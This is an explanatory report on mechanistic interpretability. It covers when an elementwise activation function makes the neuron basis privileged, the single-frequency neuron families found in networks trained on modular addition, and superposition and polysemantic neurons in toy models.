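# When neurons form clean families, and when the neuron basis is privileged

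## What a neuron basis is and when it is privileged

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. A basic question is whether they can do this one neuron at a time. They can if each neuron in a layer represents one recognisable thing. Otherwise, the meaningful units are combinations of neurons, which researchers must first find in a space with thousands of dimensions.

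The mathematical reason to start with neurons is that most networks apply a simple nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons' coordinate axes from all the other possible axes in the same space. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that the network's information lies along those axes, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

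### The parts of the network

A layer of a neural network turns one vector into another. Its basic operation is multiplication by a matrix, a grid of numbers called weights, so each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. This operation is linear. Two linear operations in a row are equivalent to a single one, so networks put a nonlinear activation function between them. The simplest common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. GELU and SiLU are similar but smooth; SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)). All three are elementwise, meaning that they act on each number in the vector separately.

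Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each token's vector separately. In an MLP block, a matrix called the up projection turns the vector into a longer one, the activation function acts on that longer vector, and a second matrix, the down projection, returns the result to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector after the activation function. Its value for a given token is its activation.

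A basis is a set of axes for describing vectors. The neuron basis has one axis for each neuron. In a layer with two neurons, (3, 1) means 3 along the first neuron's axis and 1 along the second's. If we turned the axes by 45 degrees, we would describe the same point with two different numbers. A rotation turns the whole space without changing lengths or angles. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that the text is in French. Researchers usually suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space, which may or may not lie along a neuron's axis.

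### The symmetry argument

If a network applies two matrices in a row with nothing between them, its output is W₂W₁x and its hidden vector is h = W₁x. For any rotation R, replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ changes the hidden vector to Rh but leaves the output the same for every input, because R⁻¹ and R cancel. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) works through this case and shows that R can be any invertible matrix. The coordinates of h are therefore arbitrary, in the sense that the network's outputs don't determine them.

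The trick fails when there is an elementwise activation function between the matrices. Suppose the hidden vector before the activation function is (1, −1). ReLU turns it into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector 45 degrees counterclockwise, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entry. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). If we rotate clockwise instead, we get (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Rotating back leaves this at (0, 0), a third result.

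No choice of the next matrix can make up the difference. For example, ReLU in the original network sends the vectors (0, −1.41) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0, 0) and (0.71, 0). In the rotated network, the same vectors first become (1, −1) and (1, 0), and ReLU then sends both to (1, 0). To recover the original outputs, the next matrix would have to map (1, 0) to two different vectors, which no matrix can do.

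### Changes of basis that an activation function allows

The next layer can still absorb some changes of basis, which Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) define in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. For an activation function σ, they are the invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for all x. For ReLU, these are the permutations combined with positive rescalings, so one may reorder the neurons and stretch or shrink each by a positive factor. For example, tripling the weights into a neuron and dividing the weights out of it by three leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z). A factor of −3 fails because ReLU keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero.

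GELU permits only reordering of the neurons, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), and *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) puts SiLU in the same class. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) proposes isotropic activation functions, which permit any rotation. They change a vector's length by a nonlinear rule but keep its direction, so rotating before or after the function gives the same result. Such a layer is nonlinear but singles out no axes, which shows that the privileged basis comes from applying a function elementwise, not from nonlinearity alone.

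| Activation function | Changes of basis the next matrix can undo |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| Isotropic | Any rotation |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reordering; positive rescaling of each neuron |
| Tanh | Reordering; sign flips |
| Sigmoid, GELU, SiLU | Reordering |

Reordering and rescaling relabel or stretch the neuron axes but never tilt them. For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues prove that the allowed matrices are exactly those that map the set of positive neuron axes onto itself, and that any finite set of rays preserved by all the allowed matrices must lie along neuron axes. The layer's symmetries alone therefore determine its neuron axes.

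They also tested the argument on a small image classifier. They applied either an allowed ReLU change or a random rotation to one layer of the trained network, froze everything up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). The networks recovered much better from the allowed changes than from the rotations.

A privileged basis fixes a set of axes but not their order, so neuron 17 in one training run has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a standard layer the starting weights determine which neuron gets which feature, because the usual random starting weights favour no ordering and gradient training doesn't introduce one.

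### What a neuron is in a gated MLP

Many recent language models, including the Llama family, use a gated MLP with three matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. One neuron is one coordinate of the product inside the outer brackets. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) writes it out for a single channel. Leaving out the optional bias terms, neuron j has the activation

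a_j = SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x),

where g_j and u_j are its weights in the gate and up projections, and it adds a_j times its own vector of down-projection weights, d_j, to the block's output. Suppose the gate's sum is 2 and the up projection's sum is −3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −5.3. With a gate sum of −5, SiLU gives about −0.03, and the activation shrinks to 0.1 whatever the input meant to the up projection. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can take large values of either sign.

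Both the SiLU and the multiplication work entry by entry, so the basis is again privileged. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) derives that the hidden layer has permutation symmetry, provided that one reorders the gate, up and down weights together, but not full rotation symmetry. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out a further symmetry: one can multiply a neuron's up-projection weights by any nonzero number and divide its down-projection weights by the same number without changing the output. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) makes explicit that the gate weights can't be rescaled in this way. Doubling the SiLU's input does not double its output, since SiLU(2) is 1.76 and twice SiLU(1) is 1.46.

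A gated neuron's activation can be negative, so its sign is a convention. An activation of 3 with output vector d_j adds the same vector to the layer's output as an activation of −3 with output vector −d_j. The activation's size is also a convention, so ranking gated neurons by raw activation without accounting for the length of d_j can mislead.

### Where a transformer has a privileged basis

The term "privileged basis" comes from Anthropic's research on transformer circuits. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called a basis privileged when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. Among the transformer's vectors, they counted the tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as privileged. An attention pattern measures how much one token draws on each other token, so each of its coordinates corresponds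 to a position in the text and has a meaning from the start.

MLP activations have a privileged basis, but the MLP output does not inherit it. The output is the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each weighted by its neuron's activation, and a single neuron usually changes every coordinate. The hidden layer is also typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so the output has too few coordinates to give each neuron its own. People sometimes call the residual stream's coordinates "neurons" too, but the argument for looking at neurons does not apply to them.

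The residual stream has no privileged basis because every block reads from it and writes to it through matrices. One can rotate the stream and adjust these matrices to match, and the model's behaviour stays the same. Normalisation adds a small exception. RMSNorm, the version in many open-weight models, divides the vector by its overall size, which no rotation affects, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which does depend on the axes. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that still leave behaviour the same are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Multiplying the gains into the neighbouring matrices makes all rotations possible again, so the exception depends only on how the weights are stored. Trained models nevertheless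 show unusually large values along certain residual coordinates, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally traces to the optimiser.

An attention head uses queries and keys (the vectors that determine how much one token attends to another) only through their dot product, so a change of basis in one can be cancelled by a change in the other. Similarly, a change of basis in the values can be cancelled by a change in the output matrix. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on position, reduce this freedom. For instance, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows rescaling under rotary embeddings only if both coordinates in a pair get the same factor.

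### Privileged and aligned are separate claims

The 2021 definition combines two ideas, because it defines the special status of the axes by what the features are encouraged to do. Six months later, in *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) separated them more clearly. They wrote that an elementwise activation function distinguishes one basis from all others, which makes it plausible that features align with that basis but does not guarantee it. We can tell from the architecture alone that the basis is distinguished, but we have to measure a particular trained network to find out whether its features align with that basis.

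A layer can have a privileged neuron basis even if its neurons don't each represent a single feature. For example, let a and b be two features that are never negative, and let a layer have the neurons ReLU(2a + b) and ReLU(a + 2b). ReLU privileges the two neuron axes, but feature a lies along the direction (2, 1) and feature b along (1, 2), so each neuron responds to both. The next matrix can still recover both features easily. Twice the first neuron minus the second, for instance, gives 3a. A network could work perfectly well this way, but someone examining its neurons one at a time would see the two features mixed together.

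There is evidence, at least in image classifiers, that alignment tends to appear where we would expect it from the symmetry argument. Godfrey and colleagues used network dissection, which counts how many units in a layer match a single concept from a fixed list. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as they rotated the layer away from its neuron axes. It did not fall in a version they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point. Even before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer matching units than the ordinary ResNet-50. Network dissection can only find concepts on its list, so it may miss alignment with others.

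The same paper also reports signs that the alignment is incomplete. In one experiment, a matrix that could only reorder and rescale neurons connected the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than 10%, a surprisingly small drop. With an unrestricted connecting layer, it barely fell at all. If both networks had placed the same features on single neurons, reordering and rescaling would have been enough to match the unrestricted layer, so the gap is consistent with some features being spread over several neurons.

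*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) measures alignment by counting how many activation vectors point near each privileged direction. Bird trained small image autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct images) with activation functions that privilege directions other than the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the neuron axes. Bird cautions that clustering over a whole dataset suggests that single neurons carry single concepts but does not establish it.

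Ablation is another common measurement, used to test whether a model depends on a neuron. A researcher replaces the neuron's activation with a fixed value and records how much worse the model performs. The fixed value is either zero or the neuron's average over many inputs, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose an activation stays between 1.9 and 2.1. Setting it to zero shifts the block's output by about 2d_j on every token, and the later layers may perform badly because they were trained with that constant present. Setting it to the average shifts the output by at most 0.1d_j. If the model performed much worse in the first case and no worse in the second, that would mean it relies on the constant and hardly at all on the neuron's response to the input. Researchers can also ablate any other direction by subtracting the part of the hidden vector that lies along it. Damage from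 removing a neuron therefore shows that the model used the neuron's activation, but not whether that activation represented one feature or parts of many.

Researchers interpret the evidence in roughly three ways. Some hold that neurons are the right units, because the activation function encourages features to align with individual neurons, and because the neurons in small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) form clean families. Others hold that features are distributed over many neurons, because networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions (superposition). On this view, the units must be found with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger dictionary of features from the activations. A third group holds that the activation function, the optimiser and the task together determine whether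 features align with neurons during training, so the answer can differ from one network to the next.

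## The case for neurons: single-frequency families in modular addition

The best evidence for reading a network one neuron at a time comes from small networks trained on modular addition. Researchers have worked out almost the whole computation in these networks and can describe most of the neurons with a few numbers each. The neurons fall into families, and all the neurons in a family contribute to the same part of the computation.

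### Modular addition and frequency

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, that number is 12, so five hours after nine is two, because 9 + 5 = 14 and dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The experiments usually use a prime p instead of 12. The network receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1 and has to choose the remainder of a + b from p possible answers. Each number enters as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6. There are only p² possible inputs (12,769 for p = 113), so researchers can record a neuron's activation on every one.

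The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of a neuron's response belongs to each frequency. Take a list with one value for each number j from 0 to p − 1, such as the weights from each possible value of a into one neuron. When p is odd, the transform rewrites the list as a constant plus (p − 1)/2 waves:

x_j = α₀ + Σ_k α_k cos(2πkj/p + φ_k), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

The frequency k is the number of cycles a wave completes in one trip around the clock. The amplitude α_k is the wave's height, and the phase φ_k determines where its peaks fall.

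The transform can rewrite any list in this way, even a list of random numbers, so it is informative only when a few waves account for most of the list. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full trip around the clock, so the variance of the list is the sum of the waves' variances. Each wave has variance α_k²/2, so the share explained by one frequency is its α_k² divided by the sum of all the squared amplitudes. If a list consists of waves with amplitudes 3, 1 and 1, the first explains 9/11 of the variance, or 82%. In a list of 113 random numbers, each of the 56 frequencies would explain about 2% on average.

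A neuron's activation depends on both a and b, so researchers apply the transform along both. The terms for one frequency are then the sines and cosines of a, those of b, and products of the two.

### The algorithm in a one-layer transformer

The founding result is from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo p = 113, using 30% of the pairs for training. They used weight decay of strength 1, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. They then analysed how the trained network worked internally.

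The network relies on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its embedding is a table that gives each number its starting vector. For each key frequency k, the vector for the number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. In effect, this places a on a circle at the angle wa, so adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. Wrapping around at 113 needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through exactly k full circles.

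The network has only the sines and cosines of the two angles to work with, so it has to combine them by the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The attention and MLP blocks together compute these products, which no purely linear layer could do. The last matrices then give each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, using a third identity:

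cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this step is a weighted sum, which a matrix can compute. The result equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.

With a single frequency, many wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of the modulus, 113. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. The network adds the scores from all five frequencies, and only the right answer scores high at every one.

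Several measurements support this account. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the last matrices together into a single map from neurons to logits. Ten directions in the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, account for nearly all of this map. Along those directions, the predicted waves in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. Removing the ten directions raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Keeping only these directions halved the loss.

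### From ten directions to single neurons

The evidence so far doesn't favour neurons. Each of the ten directions that carry the answer could be spread over all 512 neurons, and an analyst could have found them without looking at any individual neuron. The evidence for neurons comes from a separate test. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with terms from just one key frequency, allowing sines, cosines and products of two of them. A single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%).

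Nanda and colleagues then sorted the 433 neurons by frequency and looked at their weights to the logits. Each group wrote only to the sine and cosine of its own frequency. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group, for instance, had no other sizeable output component. The sorting used only the activations, so the match in the output weights is an independent check that the groups are real. They concluded that the model's computations are "mostly aligned with the neuron basis".

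They also tested whether the fits captured what the model uses. Replacing the activations of all 433 neurons with their fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. In a stricter test, they kept only the parts of the activations that depend on a + b as the algorithm requires. The loss fell by 77%, so the discarded parts had been adding a little noise.

This result is stronger than anything the symmetry argument could establish, because a network with a privileged basis could still have mixed all five frequencies in every neuron. An arbitrary set of axes for the same layer would usually mix them, so later work compares neurons with rotated copies of the layer. The alignment is incomplete, since the other 79 neurons fell below the 85% threshold, which is itself somewhat arbitrary.

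The key frequencies depend on the random initialization, so researchers have to identify the families again for each new network. Four more networks with the same design used the same algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

### Why one neuron per frequency isn't enough

The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group all respond to the same frequency. A network needs more than one neuron per frequency because a single neuron can only add one pattern to the logits, a wave cos(wc + ψ) over the candidate answers c, where ψ is a fixed phase. A larger activation makes the wave taller, but the peak stays over the same answers whatever a and b are.

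To move the peak, the network has to mix waves with different phases. Any wave of a given frequency is a weighted sum of cos(wc) and sin(wc), so the waves of one frequency form a plane, and a phase is an angle in that plane. Each neuron in the family contributes a wave at one angle. Because ReLU activations are never negative, two neurons can only produce the angles between their own, so it takes at least three to reach every angle.

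A family also cancels its members' errors. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derive this for an MLP with one hidden layer, in which a and b enter each neuron through the same weights. To make the algebra manageable, they use the activation function x² in place of ReLU. If a neuron's input weights form a wave with phase φ and its output weights form a wave with phase 2φ, its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

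cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the only one that points to the right answer and the only one that doesn't contain φ. If a family's phases are evenly spread, the other two terms cancel when the neurons' contributions are added, while the first term grows with every neuron. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough, because doubling or quadrupling these phases gives the same three angles in some order, and three equal waves at those angles sum to zero.

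The factor in front of the brackets doesn't cancel. It depends on a − b and is close to zero for some pairs, where the whole family contributes almost nothing and other frequencies have to supply the answer. He et al. prove that even when a network uses every frequency equally, the logits still have false peaks at 2a and 2b. These are half as high as the peak at the right answer, so the network still chooses correctly.

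In experiments with ReLU, they trained a network with 512 neurons on all the pairs for p = 23. Every neuron followed one frequency, and cosine curves fitted the weights almost perfectly. The network used all 11 possible frequencies, with phases spread evenly within each family and output phases twice the input phases. Replacing ReLU with x² or |x| after training left the accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with x or x³ lowered it to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing. Their explanation is that ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel within a family just as the unwanted terms do.

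### The MLP as numerical integration

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, give an account that deals with ReLU directly. They studied one-layer transformers with p = 59 in which attention always gives a and b equal weight. Attention can't help with the multiplication in these networks, so the MLP has to do it all. The MLP receives the average of the two embeddings, whose cosine part is

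½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

The sum a + b is already there, but at half the frequency it needs. The MLP has to double that frequency.

They found the same families as before. For most of the 512 neurons in their main network, one frequency explained over 96% of the variance of the neuron's input to ReLU, and over 98% of the variance of its output weights. The main frequency was almost always the same on both sides. For each neuron's main frequency, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. Those two facts are what the following identity requires:

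∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of phases, and the right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. The ReLU factor is the activation of a neuron with phase φ, apart from the factor that depends on a − b, and the cosine is the neuron's weight to answer c. A network with infinitely many neurons, one for each phase, would compute the integral exactly. A real family approximates it with a sum of rectangles, one for each neuron. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position, and the size of the neuron's weights determines its width.

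Yip and colleagues compared the sum over the actual neurons with the exact integral and found errors of 3% to 5% in the main network's four families. They also derived upper bounds on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. These bounds were loose, at 48% to 70%, but still below 100%, the lowest bound possible for an account that explained nothing.

On this account, a single neuron's role makes little sense in isolation, because its phase looks arbitrary until one sees the gap it fills between its neighbours. The account also suggests that removing one neuron from a large family should do little damage, since the remaining rectangles still cover most of the area. The family is thus the natural unit of explanation in these networks, although one finds it by looking at individual neurons.

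Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks to see how general this is. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output (leaving out neurons whose largest component was a constant), and 27 more had fewer than ten exceptions. The sorting into families seems more robust than the arrangement of phases within them. Of those 100 networks, 78 had phase doubling that held closely at every key frequency, and 54 had roughly evenly spaced phases. Even so, the integration error was below 10% in 82% of the families.

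### How widely the families recur

A result about one small transformer could depend on that transformer's design. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using both prime and composite moduli and many training settings. Earlier researchers had argued that some of these designs learn different algorithms because they combine a and b differently before the MLP.

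They compared neurons of different frequencies by relabelling the clock. For a neuron of frequency 14 with p = 113, this means replacing each number j with the remainder when 14j is divided by 113. On the new clock, the neuron's input weights rise and fall once. After relabelling, neurons from an MLP and from two kinds of transformer looked essentially the same. Numbers that are 8 apart on the original clock are next to each other on the new one, so 20, 28 and 36 are neighbours. The neuron responds when a and b each fall in certain neighbourhoods on the new clock, and it raises the logits of answers in a matching neighbourhood.

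The evidence for clean families is much stronger in the first layer than in later ones. In the first layer, single waves fitted the neurons' inputs very well for every design and depth. Neurons in narrow networks often had a visible second frequency, which faded as the layers got wider. In later layers, McCracken and colleagues fitted each neuron with a sum of waves, one for each frequency found in the first layer. Replacing neurons with these fits often left the accuracy at 100%, but a good fit with several waves doesn't show that a neuron has only one frequency. In transformers, the later layers also needed terms in a + b, and some neurons there combined several kinds of term.

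The number of families depends on the network's design. An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses all the frequencies, about n/2 for a modulus n, as in the experiments by He and colleagues. With a learned embedding or a second hidden layer, the network uses only a handful, and that number grows logarithmically with n. McCracken and colleagues estimate that about ln n randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer will score higher than every wrong one by a comfortable margin. For n = 113, ln n is 4.7, close to the five frequencies in Nanda's network. McCracken and colleagues don't know why the design has this effect, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

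*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports single-frequency neurons on a generalised form of modular addition. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network trained with only one neuron need not learn a single frequency. Proofs of when neurons become single-frequency, covered later in this report, depend on conditions of this kind.

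### Square waves and the meaning of "single frequency"

Most of this work describes the weights as smooth cosines. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that in ReLU MLPs with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and p = 97, the input weights of most neurons were closer to a square wave. They stayed near one positive value for half of each cycle and near one negative value for the other half, with intermediate values only around the sign changes.

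A square wave contains several Fourier frequencies. It is the sum of a cosine at its basic frequency k and smaller waves, called harmonics, at 3k, 5k and so on. In a perfect square wave, the 3k harmonic has one third of the main amplitude and the 5k harmonic one fifth, and the basic frequency explains only 81% of the variance. In Swaroop's wider networks, these ratios reached about 0.22 and 0.07, so the trained weights lie between a cosine and a perfect square wave. If these were the only two harmonics, the basic frequency would explain about 95% of the variance.

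A plausible reason for the square shape is that it works better with ReLU. Swaroop built networks by hand from ideal waves and found that, with ReLU, square input weights gave higher accuracy than cosine ones at every width tested (44% against 37% with 64 neurons, for example). With x² as the activation function, cosines did better. Networks trained with GELU, SiLU, tanh or x² did not develop square waves. Some ReLU networks don't either, since He and colleagues found near-perfect cosines at p = 23. The two set-ups differ in modulus, width, training data and whether a and b share their input weights, and any of these might matter.

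The families also form when a and b enter through separate weights. Across 15 training runs, Swaroop found that about 96% of neurons had the same dominant frequency in their weights from a, their weights from b and their output weights. The three frequencies matched in every clearly periodic neuron, and silencing the other neurons changed the accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. In the periodic neurons, the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases. The doubling that Yip and colleagues found is the special case in which a and b enter through the same weights and so have the same phase.

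Swaroop then kept only each neuron's frequency and three phases, and rebuilt the network from ideal waves. The rebuilt networks got over 99.9% of the unseen pairs right, whether the input waves were square or cosine, so the algorithm doesn't need the harmonics found in the trained weights. A harder test used networks trained with 30% of their labels randomly changed. These networks got only 0.4% of unseen pairs right, but versions rebuilt with square input waves and cosine output waves got 95.8%. The same procedure applied to random weights gave roughly chance accuracy, so the information must have come from the trained neurons. These results directly demonstrate that a neuron-by-neuron description can capture a network's algorithm.

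Other departures from a pure wave do contribute to the answer. In the networks Yip and colleagues studied, about 84% of neurons had their second-largest component at twice their main frequency, with a phase tied to the main one. This second component helps most when cos(w(a − b)/2) is near zero, which is where the main component's contribution fails. An analyst who dismissed the last few percent of variance as noise would miss this effect.

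The percentages also depend on whether they are measured before or after ReLU. ReLU sets the negative half of a wave to zero, which adds new frequencies. If a neuron's input is a perfect cosine, only 84% of the variance in its activation is at that frequency, and most of the rest is at twice that frequency. So the 96% that Yip and colleagues measured before ReLU isn't comparable with the 85% threshold that Nanda and colleagues applied after ReLU, using a formula that also allowed products of waves.

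"Single frequency" is best understood as describing a neuron's basic pattern. On a clock relabelled for its frequency, the neuron's input weights have one high stretch and one low stretch, whether the change between them is smooth or abrupt. The frequencies and phases of the smaller components follow from those of the main one, so these components don't represent anything separate. But no relabelling would reduce a neuron to one simple cycle if it responded strongly to both frequency 14 and frequency 41, with unrelated phases. Checking the frequencies and phases of the remaining components can distinguish these two cases, which a threshold on explained variance can't do.

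## The case for distributed features: superposition and polysemantic neurons

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition had 512 neurons and only five frequencies to represent. A language model has to represent languages, names, grammar, programming syntax and many facts, so it probably has far more features than neurons. In that case, the features can't each have their own neuron, and someone who examines neurons one at a time will mostly find mixtures of features.

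### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons also appear in image classifiers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to a 2016 paper on image classifiers, and quotes a 2017 description of a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies.

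A polysemantic neuron can look specialized if we examine only its strongest responses. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to the phrase "prime factors" and to a long list of unrelated phrases. In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe". Those 20 examples omit nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

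Polysemantic neurons don't by themselves show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that two features stored along perpendicular directions can still be mixed across two neurons, much as a and b were in the earlier example. Superposition is a stronger claim because it requires more features than dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

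### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this in training. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they made up data with known ones. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, which they call its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a hidden vector h = Wx with only m coordinates, and the network then has to rebuild the input:

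x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying the hidden vector by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each feature's direction, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by a fixed weight called the feature's importance.

Two features interfere if their directions aren't perpendicular. When feature j is active, the output for feature i also includes x_j times the dot product of the two directions. Without the final ReLU, storing extra features never reduces the error by more than their interference increases it, so the network stores the m most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the rest. If every feature is always active, the network does the same even with the ReLU. But as the features become sparser, the network with the ReLU begins to store additional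 features along overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

Interference causes little error because the ReLU removes it when it is negative, and a slightly negative bias removes it when it is positive but small. Most of the remaining error arises when overlapping features are active together. If features are independent and each is active with probability p, two given features are both active with probability p². The error from dropping a feature altogether falls only in proportion to p, so for rare features, accepting the interference produces less error than dropping the feature.

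For example, a model can represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. Suppose the biases are zero. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the hidden vector's dot products with the three directions are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. ReLU turns these into 0.8, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly. If the second feature is also active, with value 0.6, the first output is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the second is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If all three are active with equal values, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

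The average squared error of this arrangement is 0.375p² + 0.125p³. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and guess a constant for the third, which gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. For p = 0.05, the triangle's error is 0.00095 and the alternative's is 0.016, about 17 times as large. For p = 1, the triangle's error is six times the alternative's. The two errors are equal when each feature is active about 49% of the time.

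Elhage and colleagues found such triangles in trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. They also found pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, pentagons and tetrahedra, though they suspected that some of this neatness was specific to the toy model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) shows that in a related model, features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square) exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is active with probability p, and is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when active, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it meets this condition when p is below one third.

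### Adding an activation function to the hidden layer

The hidden layer in this model has no activation function, and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They used ten features and five neurons, and made each feature three quarters as important as the one before. For each network they show, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

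| Probability that a feature is active | How the best network uses its five neurons |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Each neuron represents one feature |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Three neurons represent one feature each; two share three features |
| About 0.15 | Two neurons represent one feature each; three share five |
| About 0.12 | One neuron represents one feature; four share six |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | All five neurons share eight features |
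| 0.04 or less | Each feature uses a pair of neurons |

In this network, neurons start to share features once each feature is active less than about half the time. The ReLU privileges the neuron axes in every row of the table, so a privileged basis isn't enough to make neurons monosemantic. It still affects how the network represents features, since dense features use the neuron axes and even the sparsest features occupy small sets of neurons instead of arbitrary directions.

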